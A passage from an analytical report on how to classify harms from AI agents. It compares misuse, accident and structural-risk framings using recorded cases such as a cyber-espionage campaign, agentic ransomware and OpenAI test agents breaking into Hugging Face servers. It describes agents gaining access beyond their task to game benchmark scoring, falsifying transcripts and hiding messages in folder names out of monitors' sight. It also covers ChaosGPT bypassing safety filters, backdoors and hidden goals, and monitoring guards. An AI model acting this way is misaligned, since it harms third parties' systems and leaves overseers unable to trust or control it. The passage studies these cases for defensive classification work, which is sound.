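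Suppose a developer improves its model's refusals, halving the chance of success for any group that depends on the model. If only one of the six groups depends on it, the server's risk falls from 88% to about 86%. If all six do, it falls to about 62%. The structural argument is therefore stronger for operators, who are numerous, than for leading developers, who are few. exploit_agent's operator ran some models on private hardware but also used advanced commercial models, presumably because they were better at something. Refusals by those models would have hindered the operator. The commercial models' advantage will shrink if open-weight models catch up.

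The calculation also assumes that attackers don't care whom they attack and that jailing one doesn't deter others. GTG-1002 chose its targets, so stopping that group could have spared a particular ministry or company altogether. The assumption that one attacker can replace another is more realistic for indiscriminate attacks on known flaws, which account for much of the recent growth.

### Krueger, Shah and the word "accident"

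In his 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger compared existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) to climate change. Without regulation, he expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to everyone else. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the people responsible, some of whom almost certainly knew better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger thought that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

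Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that "accident" often does assign blame when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggested that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but he still thought the word often described reality better. He argued that people who hear "accident" conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

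Steven Byrnes also defended the word "accident". He pointed out that the presidential commission that investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant still assigned plenty of blame. He wanted to keep a word for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not want. But he agreed that accident and misuse should not be the only two options, since two countries at war might both use AI as intended and wipe out humanity in the crossfire. Krueger said his main objection was to this either-or choice, so the two disagreed less than their long exchange might suggest.

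If a malicious person tries to become a dictator with an AI they can't control, Rob Bensinger would call the outcome an accident, because what they wanted makes no difference if they can't achieve it. By that rule, the theft in the clinic case is misuse and the patient's injury is an accident.

Only part of Krueger's argument applies to attacks by agents. He rejected "misuse" because almost nobody wants extinction, but the extortionist of 2025 did want the victims' money. His objection to "accident" applies better to developers. When Byrnes asked about disasters that nobody wanted, Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Developers have now published several reports of criminals using their agents, so they can hardly call the next such attack unforeseeable.

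### A perspective or a category

Krueger claims that most existential risk from AI is structural, but this conflicts with the primer he recommended, Sam Clarke's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Clarke treats structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risk is structural. One can instead ask how important incentives are as a cause of a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. Clarke accepts that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague.

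Clarke later doubted that even this much theory was helpful. In a comment under the post, he wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through "a complicated mixture of all three". One could call a harm misuse if it is mostly due to malice, an accident if mostly due to incompetence, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

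Suppose an attack with a copied version of ARTEX needed an operator who wanted to steal, a victim who had neglected an update, and norms of open publication that let the operator get the tool. If any one of these had been missing, the attack would have failed, so it makes no sense to ask which of them mostly caused it.

### Whether anyone is left responsible

Critics can object that "structural" fits almost any harm. Pickpockets depend on crowded trains, and arresting one may not make a station noticeably safer, but few people would call a stolen wallet a structural risk. Kilian himself writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If so, the label does little to distinguish one attack from another.

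The argument that changing one actor would not prevent the harm also gives each actor an excuse. A developer can say that a rival would have released a similar agent, and each of the six groups that exploited the BeyondTrust flaw can point to the other five. They may all be right that the risk would have been the same without them, but they may still have done wrong, just as a hired killer is guilty of murder even if someone else would have taken the job.

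Defenders of the structural view can accept this, because they can use the view to decide who should do what even if it doesn't settle who is to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assign the work to legislatures, agencies and courts, which can change the rules for all competitors at once. They add that regulators often lack money and expertise. They also note that no comparable authority exists internationally, though states have sometimes cooperated, as in the Montreal Protocol.

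Other tasks belong to companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, argues that risk depends on how a system is put together, so defences should go where they will do the most good. A design that removes the hazard is better still. With known software flaws, the hazard is the delay between a repair's release and its installation. A software maker that installs repairs automatically can shorten that delay for all its customers, whichever group is attacking them. In the clinic case, a second copy of the patient records would have protected the patient from the agent, a fire or a failed update, though the operator would be just as guilty of the theft.

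This defence works best if structure is a perspective, as Clarke proposed, but it gives little support to a separate category for attacks that are neither misuse nor accidents. It also depends on someone accepting the tasks. If the regulator has too few staff to act and no rule requires the software maker to do so, Shah's worry about the word "structural" is justified.

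## Proposed hybrid categories and schemes that replace the three boxes

Misuse, accident and structural risk each describe part of what happens when a criminal's agent does damage. Some researchers have therefore proposed hybrids of these categories, and others would replace all three.

Doubts about the categories predate capable agents. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, observed that people often sort AI disasters by who wanted them. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if it happened through error against the wishes of those in power. Grace found these concepts less helpful for specific scenarios. In one she thought likely, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they do not care about. It is hard to point to an error, since the group gets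 what it asked for, but its members need not have wanted anything bad to happen. The thief in the clinic case is in a similar position, because he gets his customer list and loses nothing when a patient is injured.

### Overlapping areas

The smallest change is to keep the categories and let a case belong to several. Shah and colleagues do this with their four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. For a mixed case, they expect that relying mainly on the safeguards for each area involved will still be productive. A developer can then prepare four sets of safeguards and combine them as needed, instead of preparing a separate set for each of the eleven possible mixtures (six pairs, four triples and one of all four).

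The advice depends on safeguards designed for one area still working when another is present. That is doubtful in the clinic case, which combines misuse with a mistake. Shah and colleagues list four ways to reduce mistakes: make the system more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, check its actions with protective software they call shields, and release it in stages. An honest operator has good reason to help with these. A thief who leaves an agent overnight in a stranger's network doesn't know the stakes, and he may well remove a shield that slows the agent down. Making the agent more capable could protect the clinic from mistakes, but it would also make the agent better at stealing.

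Shah and colleagues recognise the general problem but leave safeguards for particular combinations to future work. Their paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope, so its detailed advice covers the theft in the clinic case much better than the injury.

### Deliberately released agents

Hendrycks and colleagues count agents with malicious operators as misuse, but within that category they treat building an agent with a harmful goal and releasing it as a distinct danger. They discuss this danger alongside bioterrorism and propaganda, not with rogue AIs that escape their makers' control.

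Their example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project launched a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent instructed to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality." ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people. It got no further because it could not plan far ahead, break into computers, or survive and spread. Agents can now at least break into computers.

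The reason for calling this misuse is that a person chose the dangerous goal. That reason fits ChaosGPT but fits some other cases less well. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some people may release agents because they believe AI should succeed humanity, or because they have grown attached to an AI companion and think it deserves rights. Hendrycks and colleagues define malicious use as using AI to cause devastation, and someone who frees an agent out of sympathy is not doing that.

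The classification also depends entirely on how the agent started. If a more capable ChaosGPT copied itself to other servers and ignored an order to stop, the person who launched it would be as powerless as everyone else. Stopping it would pose the same problem as stopping an agent that had escaped from a laboratory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would put the two agents in different categories even if they behaved identically from then on.

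Few of the recorded attacks fit this description, because most criminals want something specific and try to keep control. Even exploit_agent, which broke into computers with no human involved, is a doubtful example. Otto reports that investigators also found a script that deleted rival attackers' webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. The operator apparently wanted to keep the victims' servers for private use, a much more ordinary aim than letting an agent loose.

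### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo (2024) proposed merging misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI and offered as a provocation. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to do something by themselves. In his view, what follows will look much the same as when an AI system decides on its own to do harm, except for "the very first bit". Ngo doubted that this first bit was the best place to divide the threats, partly because many of the same technical safeguards serve against both.

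The attacks recorded since then support his prediction to different degrees. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people kept returning to approve the next stage, so human involvement continued well after the start. The exploit_agent case is closer to what he predicted.

Ngo also argues that it matters more which actors are involved. People usually discuss biological weapons as misuse by terrorists, which is a reason not to publish the parameters of powerful models. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state would have the AI whether or not anyone published its parameters. If states are the main worry, one might want more open models, because they help with defence. The threat from misalignment also depends on the actors involved. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that a company has deployed to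 a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

He therefore proposed the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. It may be unclear whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, but Ngo thinks that most of the time we don't need to know. He offered no clear classification of coalitions, but noted that they range from small actors to large ones. People who fear small actors worry about AI being too widely available, while people who fear large ones worry about it being too concentrated. He hoped a common frame would keep AI safety from splitting into two camps over this.

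In the Hugging Face intrusion, knowing who was behind the agents made little difference to the emergency response but a great deal to what should happen afterwards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. The company detected and responded to the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, as Ngo would expect. But it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had had "no malicious intent", and it became unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

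An ordinary theft is harder to fit into Ngo's definition. A thief who sends an agent to copy a customer list wants money, and few people would call that grabbing power. One could count money as a form of power, and Ngo's inclusion of law-breaking corporations suggests that he meant the term fairly broadly, but then a pickpocket would be grabbing power too. If the term covers only power over governments or whole societies, the definition leaves out the extortionist of 2025 and most other criminals who have used agents. GTG-1002 falls somewhere in between, since states spy partly to gain power over other states.

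The word "coalition" is also a problem. GTG-1002 deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so it would be odd to count Claude as a member of the group. At Hugging Face, the agents formed something like a group, but OpenAI describes what they did as "a byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. They gained access to other people's servers to find answers, and that access is at most a means to power.

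"Misaligned" also needs a standard, because an agent that does exactly what a thief wants is aligned with the thief. The AI systems of two armies at war would each be misaligned with the other side. Ngo's definition addresses this with the word "illegitimate", but the government behind an espionage campaign will often consider it legitimate. The definition therefore works best for groups whose aims nearly everyone rejects, such as terrorists, and those cases were already easy to classify.

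### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Another proposal gives up the search for a boundary between misuse and misalignment and places systems on a scale, according to how much they decide for themselves. Four imagined systems from the year 2028 illustrate the idea:

- A financial firm's trading model makes money partly by exploiting customers' private information, because its instructions did not cover the law in enough detail.
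- A group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It asks an agent to develop a plan and present it before acting. The agent decides on kidnapping an official and, to check that this would work, arranges a trial run on a stranger, who ends up locked in a room. The group then drops the plan and erases the records without ever learning about the stranger.
- Testers at a laboratory ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It does so and escapes to the internet.
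- The builders of a system tell it to choose its own goals, and it gradually takes control of nearly all the world's capital.

All four systems are following instructions in some sense, and none of them suddenly develops a will of its own. An agent could become dangerous through a mixture of careless instructions, flawed training and known kinds of malfunction, so on this view it is pointless to ask where misuse ends and "real" AI risk begins.

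The kidnapping resembles the clinic case. The group is malicious, but it did not want the stranger locked up, so the captivity is an accident during misuse. People generally want an assistant to test a complicated plan before relying on it, so the same behaviour would look clever if the agent had been organising a surprise party. This helps explain why a developer cannot simply train this initiative out of its agents.

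A scale works well for a single quantity, but autonomy has several parts. GTG-1002's agents chose methods but not targets, while the extortionist's agent was more closely supervised but set the ransom. Neither clearly had more autonomy, so ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of choice counts.

The scale also leaves out what the operator wanted. Both exploit_agent and the agents at Hugging Face would be near the top, although one operator was a criminal and the other was running a test. A higher position also doesn't mean more danger, because a closely supervised agent used by a competent spy may do far more harm than an unsupervised one that keeps making mistakes.

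### Coding each harm on several dimensions

Some schemes use several scales instead of one. The best known is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and codes 1,480 of them by who or what causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI system is deployed.

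The paper attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans (37% elsewhere in the text). It put another 21% in a category called "Other"; the total is 101% because of rounding. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and the rest had no clearly specified intent. Risks that arise after deployment made up 62% and those that arise before it 13%, while 25% spanned both periods or had no stated timing. These shares reflect what people who write about AI risk have chosen to list, so they don't indicate how often each kind of harm occurs.

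The question about timing is useful for the Hugging Face intrusion. An internal research model that OpenAI had not released was responsible for much of the activity, so most of the incident counts as pre-deployment. None of the original three categories shows this, and only 13% of the coded risks are pre-deployment.

The question about intent is harder to answer. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but they do not specify whose goal. OpenAI was running a test and did not expect the intrusion, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in search of solutions were trying to get into its servers. Two coders could therefore both follow the definition and disagree about whether the intrusion was intentional.

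The scheme also has trouble classifying attacks by agents with malicious operators, because it gives each risk a single cause and puts risks that arise from people and AI systems acting together under "Other". Risks whose cause is ambiguous or missing from the original document go there too. The GTG-1002 campaign, where Anthropic documented who did what at each stage, could therefore get the same code as a risk with no recorded cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI simplifies reality, and note that earlier classifications rarely had any theory of how the two interact.

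Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions and allows a combination of humans and AI as a cause in its own right. Besides intent and cause, the scheme records:

- whether the AI system succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful
- whether one agent was involved or several interacting ones
- whether events followed a simple chain or a complex path with feedback, which people often call structural
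- whether the harm stayed with those directly involved or reached outsiders
- whether the harm was a direct effect or a further consequence of one

The last of these dimensions fits harm beyond the plan well. Chin defines a second-order risk as an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. In the clinic case, the patient's injury is a consequence of the server outage. Chin also recommends mapping each risk as a path from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. Here the hazard is an agent that can break into networks, the event is the outage and the harm is the injury. This path preserves the link between the theft and the injury, which a set of labels would lose.

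Some of the labels are hard to apply, even for Chin. The paper codes the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, human, single-agent and direct, which seems reasonable. But it also codes the harm as "internalized", meaning that it mostly stays with those directly involved. Most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the attacker or the AI system, so "externalized" seems the better label.

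*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a monitoring model designed specifically for agents. The model reads the full record of what an agent did, because an agent can act dangerously and still end with a harmless-looking message. It classifies unsafe behaviour on three axes: where the risk came from (8 sources), how the agent's behaviour went wrong (11 kinds of failure) and what harm resulted (10 kinds), which gives 880 possible combinations.

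The argument for separate axes is that existing lists mix different kinds of thing. They often put prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) next to unauthorised access, although the first is a source of risk and the second is a consequence. The same objection applies to the original three categories. "Misuse" refers to a person's purpose, "accident" to the absence of one and "structural risk" to the surroundings, so a single attack can be all three. Keeping the axes apart is not easy, however. *AgentDoG* itself describes unauthorised access as a real-world harm in one passage and as a feature of the agent's behaviour in another.

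On these axes, the source of the theft in the clinic case is a malicious user, and the harm is a breach of confidentiality. The injury has the same source, but the failure is flawed planning, a category that includes not anticipating foreseeable consequences, and the harm is to someone's health.

The scheme is less informative about the agent's decision to obey. The nearest kind of failure is "improper tool use", which covers both using a harmless tool where doing so would break the law and typing in the wrong settings. A monitor could therefore give the same label to an agent that robbed a company and one that made a clerical error. The list of sources includes users, tools, the environment and the agent's own faults, but has no separate entry for other agents, which urged one another on at Hugging Face.

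### Agents as a class of their own

Some schemes give agents a separate category. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) set out the scheme that the auditing company Eticas uses to examine AI systems. Its ten main categories include "Agentic AI" and "Security and Misuse". They argue that the major regulations were written before agents became a common way to deploy AI, and that a separate category exposes the resulting gap.

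That reason makes sense for an auditor, who needs to know what to test. For classifying harm, however, having both "Agentic AI" and "Security and Misuse" as categories creates a new overlap, because a criminal's agent belongs under both. *AgentDoG* objects to this sort of scheme, which mixes kinds of system with kinds of problem.

A more promising idea in the same paper is to separate each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. An AI model can leak private information because it memorised the information in training or because a user just entered it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat this as one risk with two mechanisms, which they grade differently. Memorisation gets the worst severity score once the model reveals the information in 30% of trials. For information the user entered, the threshold is 60%, because the user at least knew it was there. One could describe theft by an agent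 in the same way, with mechanisms that include a false cover story, a model retrained to stop refusing, and a model that never learned to refuse.

The security company Sysdig went further and classed an attacker it named JADEPUFFER as an "agentic threat actor", meaning one whose ability to attack comes from an AI model. In computer security, a threat actor is normally a person or group. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* describes the extortion attack, in which a language model broke in, stole credentials and destroyed databases, apparently with no human operating it.

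The label accurately describes where the skill came from, but somebody still stood to receive the money. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reported that the agent did not carry out every step of the attack but made the work faster and simpler for "the threat actor", meaning the agent's operator. If investigators use the same term for the agent and its operator, readers may conclude that nobody was behind the attack.

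### The schemes applied to four cases

The table applies the original categories and the five main proposals to three recorded cases and the clinic case. The last column uses Slattery and colleagues' coding.

| Case | Original three categories | Overlapping areas | Deliberately released agents | Misaligned coalitions | Degree of autonomy | Cause, intent and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Misuse | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Malicious use, but the operators kept control | Yes, if spying counts as grabbing power | Medium: people approved the main stages | Human or "Other"; intentional; after deployment |
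| exploit_agent | Misuse | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Malicious use, and the nearest to a released agent | Unclear, because the operator's aim is unknown | High: no approvals during the intrusion | Human or "Other"; intentional; after deployment |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Accident | Misalignment | Not malicious use | A group of agents, but perhaps not one seeking power | High: the agents chose the target | AI; intent depends on whose goal counts; mostly before deployment |
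| Clinic case | Misuse (theft) and accident (injury) | Misuse and a mistake | Malicious use, with no separate place for the injury | No, unless every theft counts | High: nobody supervised the agent overnight | Theft: human, intentional. Injury: AI, unintentional. Both after deployment |

Only the autonomy scale clearly separates GTG-1002, whose agents had to wait for a person's approval, from exploit_agent, whose agents did not. The other schemes class both as deliberate attacks. However, the autonomy scale also puts exploit_agent close to the Hugging Face intrusion, because it does not distinguish deliberate attacks from careless testing.

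The category of misaligned coalitions distinguishes least between the cases. This is deliberate, since Ngo wants defenders to treat an attack the same way whoever leads it. But the category leaves out the operator's purpose, without which a court could not tell GTG-1002 from OpenAI. The category of deliberately released agents describes a real danger precisely, but it adds little about these four cases because none clearly belongs in it.

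In the clinic case, it is difficult to describe the theft and the injury separately without losing the connection between them. The overlap approach records that misuse and a mistake were both present, but not that one led to the other. Coding by cause, intent and timing describes each harm accurately but turns one night's events into two unrelated entries. Of the schemes considered here, only Chin's paths from hazard to harm keep the sequence.

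Most of the proposals also omit structural causes. Shah and colleagues keep an area for them, and Chin has a dimension for complex paths, but neither the autonomy scale nor the three axes of *AgentDoG* cover commercial pressure. Slattery and colleagues list competition between developers in a separate classification by type of risk, not among the causes. The entries in the table would all be the same even if a hundred other groups had been ready to run the GTG-1002 campaign.

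Each added dimension gives people another chance to disagree, which is a reason not to combine all these schemes. Slattery and colleagues use only three dimensions, and they have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently with them. For example, if two people agreed 90% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements were independent, they would give a case identical codes on all three dimensions about 73% of the time (0.9³), and on all seven of Chin's dimensions about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

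## Whether the categories can be told apart, and whether they need different safeguards

People responding to an attack can use a label such as "misuse" or "misalignment" only if they can tell in time which one applies. The label matters less if the same safeguards work in either case. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents provides evidence on both points.

### How long it took to identify the agents

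The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to OpenAI, they gained administrative access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. Nobody established whose agents they were until 20 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent system has broken in, and that it does not know which model the agents use |
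| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its test systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and reports that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation |
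| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. It could tell that software had run the whole attack, and it could see which systems and credentials the intruder had reached. The agents lacked restraint because a developer was testing its own models with weakened safeguards, but Hugging Face did not consider that explanation. It considered only that an attacker had defeated the safeguards of a hosted model or was using an open-weight model that had none.

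The OpenAI server name was an ambiguous clue. Criminals sometimes attack from other victims' computers, so the name could also have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI.

The stolen material was another clue. The agents took private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark for hacking skills, and most thieves would have little use for those files. But this might not have been enough to tell a runaway test from a crime. Suppose that 2% of such intrusions come from runaway tests and the rest from criminals, and that benchmark files are taken in half of the runaway tests but only 1% of the criminal intrusions. Out of 10,000 intrusions, 100 runaway tests and 98 criminal intrusions would involve such files, so a victim who noticed the theft would still face roughly even odds that it came from a runaway test.

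The agents' motives were even harder to judge from outside. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, but a careful spy would behave in much the same way. Fortune also suggested that the models may not have thought they were cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts some agents wrote down.

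OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get test solutions, but the independent inquiry that Greenblatt summarises concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. To reach that conclusion, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models. The transcripts were not wholly reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

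A victim has none of this material. A developer has it if the agents run on its own systems, which is how Anthropic could read the cover story the GTG-1002 spies told Claude. If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, only the operator has it. Whether anyone can tell misuse from misalignment therefore depends heavily on where the model runs.

### How far people agree when they classify incidents

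People who catalogue AI incidents have more time than a victim does, though they usually have less information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that some of their schemes record the harm an incident did, while others record its cause. Only schemes that record the cause can show whether people agree about intent.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether people can tell the categories apart. The researchers had two people independently code 1,331 incidents involving children, and calculated their agreement on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat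 their findings about failures as provisional. Agreement was lowest at two boundaries, one of which was between malicious and merely improper use.

That boundary is close to the one between misuse and accident. However, most of these incidents do not resemble an attack by an agent, and some are easier to classify. For example, when pupils use an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, the app clearly has no plan of its own. Agreement on how to classify incidents involving agents could well be lower.

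The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which two experts classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act, again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). They also rated each incident's cause, intent and timing, for 30 ratings in all. Eight language models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings more often than the experts had first matched each other, so the experts must have disagreed at first on some of the 30. This doesn't show that the models were better judges, because a settled answer is easier to match than another person's first attempt.

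The public tracker, which relies on a language model, tags about half of all reported incidents as intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. However, Mylius, who developed the original tool, advised readers in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) to treat its trends as illustrative until further checks were done.

When an AI agent is involved, even who acted can be unclear. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events and records whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person acted on. It flags 113 of them (23%) as debatable on this point. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the existing one, so the paper rightly reports no rate of agreement. These doubts matter much more to someone classifying a single attack than they do for the totals, which they affect only moderately. Real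 harm followed in 33% of the cases where an agent acted, and this share would stay between 27% and 42% however one resolved the debatable records.

People may find it easier to agree on how an attack worked, such as whether a web page contained hidden instructions, than on what somebody wanted. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by root cause. The largest category, with 82 incidents, is instructions from an untrusted source. One author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the label every time. However, agreement on all 30 is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10%, and confirming a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

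*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 cases and divides six mechanisms of harm into intentional and unintentional. CSET does not seem to have published how often its coders agreed on whether harm was intentional.

Editors at the AI Incident Database, which supplied CSET's cases, regard some uncertainty about causes as unavoidable. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which coders mark a cause either as known or as only likely or possible. The MIT team suggests scoring how relevant each category is instead of choosing one. Either method would suit an incident involving a criminal's agent better than the one in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which assigns each incident one value for cause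 and one for intent.

### Which safeguards work against both

The Hugging Face agents had done their work a week before anyone identified them, so a safeguard that depended on first identifying the source would have come too late. Some safeguards work without that information, but Shah and colleagues disagree with Ngo about how many. Shah and colleagues divide risks by the safeguards each one needs, while Ngo thinks much of the work against misuse also helps against misalignment.

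Against misuse, Shah and colleagues would restrict who can use a dangerous model, protect its parameters from theft, train it to refuse and monitor how people use it. Against misalignment, they would try to train a model that behaves well, then monitor it and limit its access in case the training fails. Both approaches include monitoring and limits on access, but checking which customers may use a model is quite different from limiting which servers the model can reach.

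Monitoring is the strongest of the paired safeguards Ngo uses to make his case. A developer needs logs, software that flags dangerous activity and staff who respond, whether it is watching its users or its models. The Hugging Face case supports him. OpenAI's public products have classifiers that detect and block high-risk hacking, but the company had turned these off for the test (OpenAI, 2026). It later concluded in a technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, although no malicious user was involved. This is the company's own judgement, but it is believable because a break-in produces similar commands whether or not a malicious user is behind it. A developer who removes such a guardrail for a test with trusted staff therefore also loses protection against the model.

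People's beliefs about the source of suspicious activity can still affect how they respond. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it did not have to stop, which they would be very unlikely to say about an outside hacker.

Another of Ngo's pairs matches backdoors with hidden goals. A backdoor is a trigger that somebody has planted in a model, such as a phrase that makes it abandon its usual rules. A model with a hidden goal behaves well until circumstances favour that goal. In both cases, researchers look for inputs that radically change the model's behaviour, so the same search methods may help. The two are less alike when it comes to prevention. Developers can try to keep saboteurs away from the training data, but a hidden goal can arise from training that nobody has tampered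 with. Its trigger might also be the absence of supervision, which is difficult to reproduce in a supervised test.

Ngo also compares secret messages between AI systems with jailbreaks, since in both cases an input leads a model to do something bad. Training a model to resist bad suggestions should help with both. But a filter on what users type would not have helped at Hugging Face, because the agents wrote their messages into the names of folders on a software server. To catch the messages, OpenAI would have had to watch a channel it had not intended for communication.

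Some safeguards work mainly against one category of harm. Identity checks on customers do nothing against a faulty agent with an honest operator, and OpenAI would have passed any check it applies to its customers. Correcting a training process that rewards cheating does little to stop a thief who wants an obedient model. The table shows roughly where each kind of safeguard helps.

| Safeguard | Criminal using a hosted model | Criminal running an open-weight model | Faulty agent with an honest operator |
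|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Help, unless the criminal uses a stolen account | No effect | No effect |
| Monitoring by the developer | Helps | No effect | Helps, if the model runs on the developer's systems |
| Training the model to refuse | Helps | The criminal can remove it | Helps if the agent recognises a step as forbidden |
| Correcting rewards for cheating | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
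| Confining the agent | Helps if the deployer controls the limits | No effect | Helps if the agent cannot break out |
| Repairing the target's software | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Ngo's claim holds best for safeguards that act on behaviour, and worst for those that act on a person's access or a model's training. A potential victim's own defences depend least on the source of an attack. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, and it would have had to do the same if the attacker had been a criminal.

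Identity checks exist partly because behaviour is a poor guide to intent. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, because a request to examine malicious commands looks much like a request to use them. The company turned to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. OpenAI later solved the access problem by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work.

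### Whether one defence works equally well across sources

Some tests of agents separate harm by its source. OS-Harm, a benchmark that Kuntz and colleagues released in 2025, covers agents that use a computer much as a person does. Its 150 tasks fall into three groups: deliberate misuse by the user, hidden instructions from a third party, and misbehaviour by the model itself. The models tested often complied with misuse, were fairly vulnerable to hidden instructions and occasionally did unsafe things unprompted. Those models are now old, but the division remains useful because a test that covers only one source can miss many failures from the others. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent, begin with an attacker, while their registry contains 92 failures that involve no attacker.

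Li and colleagues showed with twelve models that a good score against one source is a poor predictor of scores against the others. That finding concerns the models themselves. A guard, a separate program that checks an agent's steps and can stop them, might do better.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called VANGUARD, trained on 75,180 simulated examples whose risks came from the user, the environment (such as a retrieved file or an email) or the agent's own errors. At each step, the guard predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, then judges whether it is safe to continue. In one example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver for a new task. Nobody intends any harm and the update looks harmless on its own, but it would break software that the agent had set up earlier for the same user.

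Xiong and colleagues compared VANGUARD with six other defences on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack or unsafe behaviour succeeded, for VANGUARD and three of the others.

| Defence | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Sandwich Defense | 10.9% | 25.5% | 28.8% | 84.4% |
| LlamaFirewall | 6.2% | 21.8% | 14.5% | 53.0% |
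| Qwen3-8B, a general language model used as a guard | 6.6% | 12.8% | 12.3% | 32.3% |
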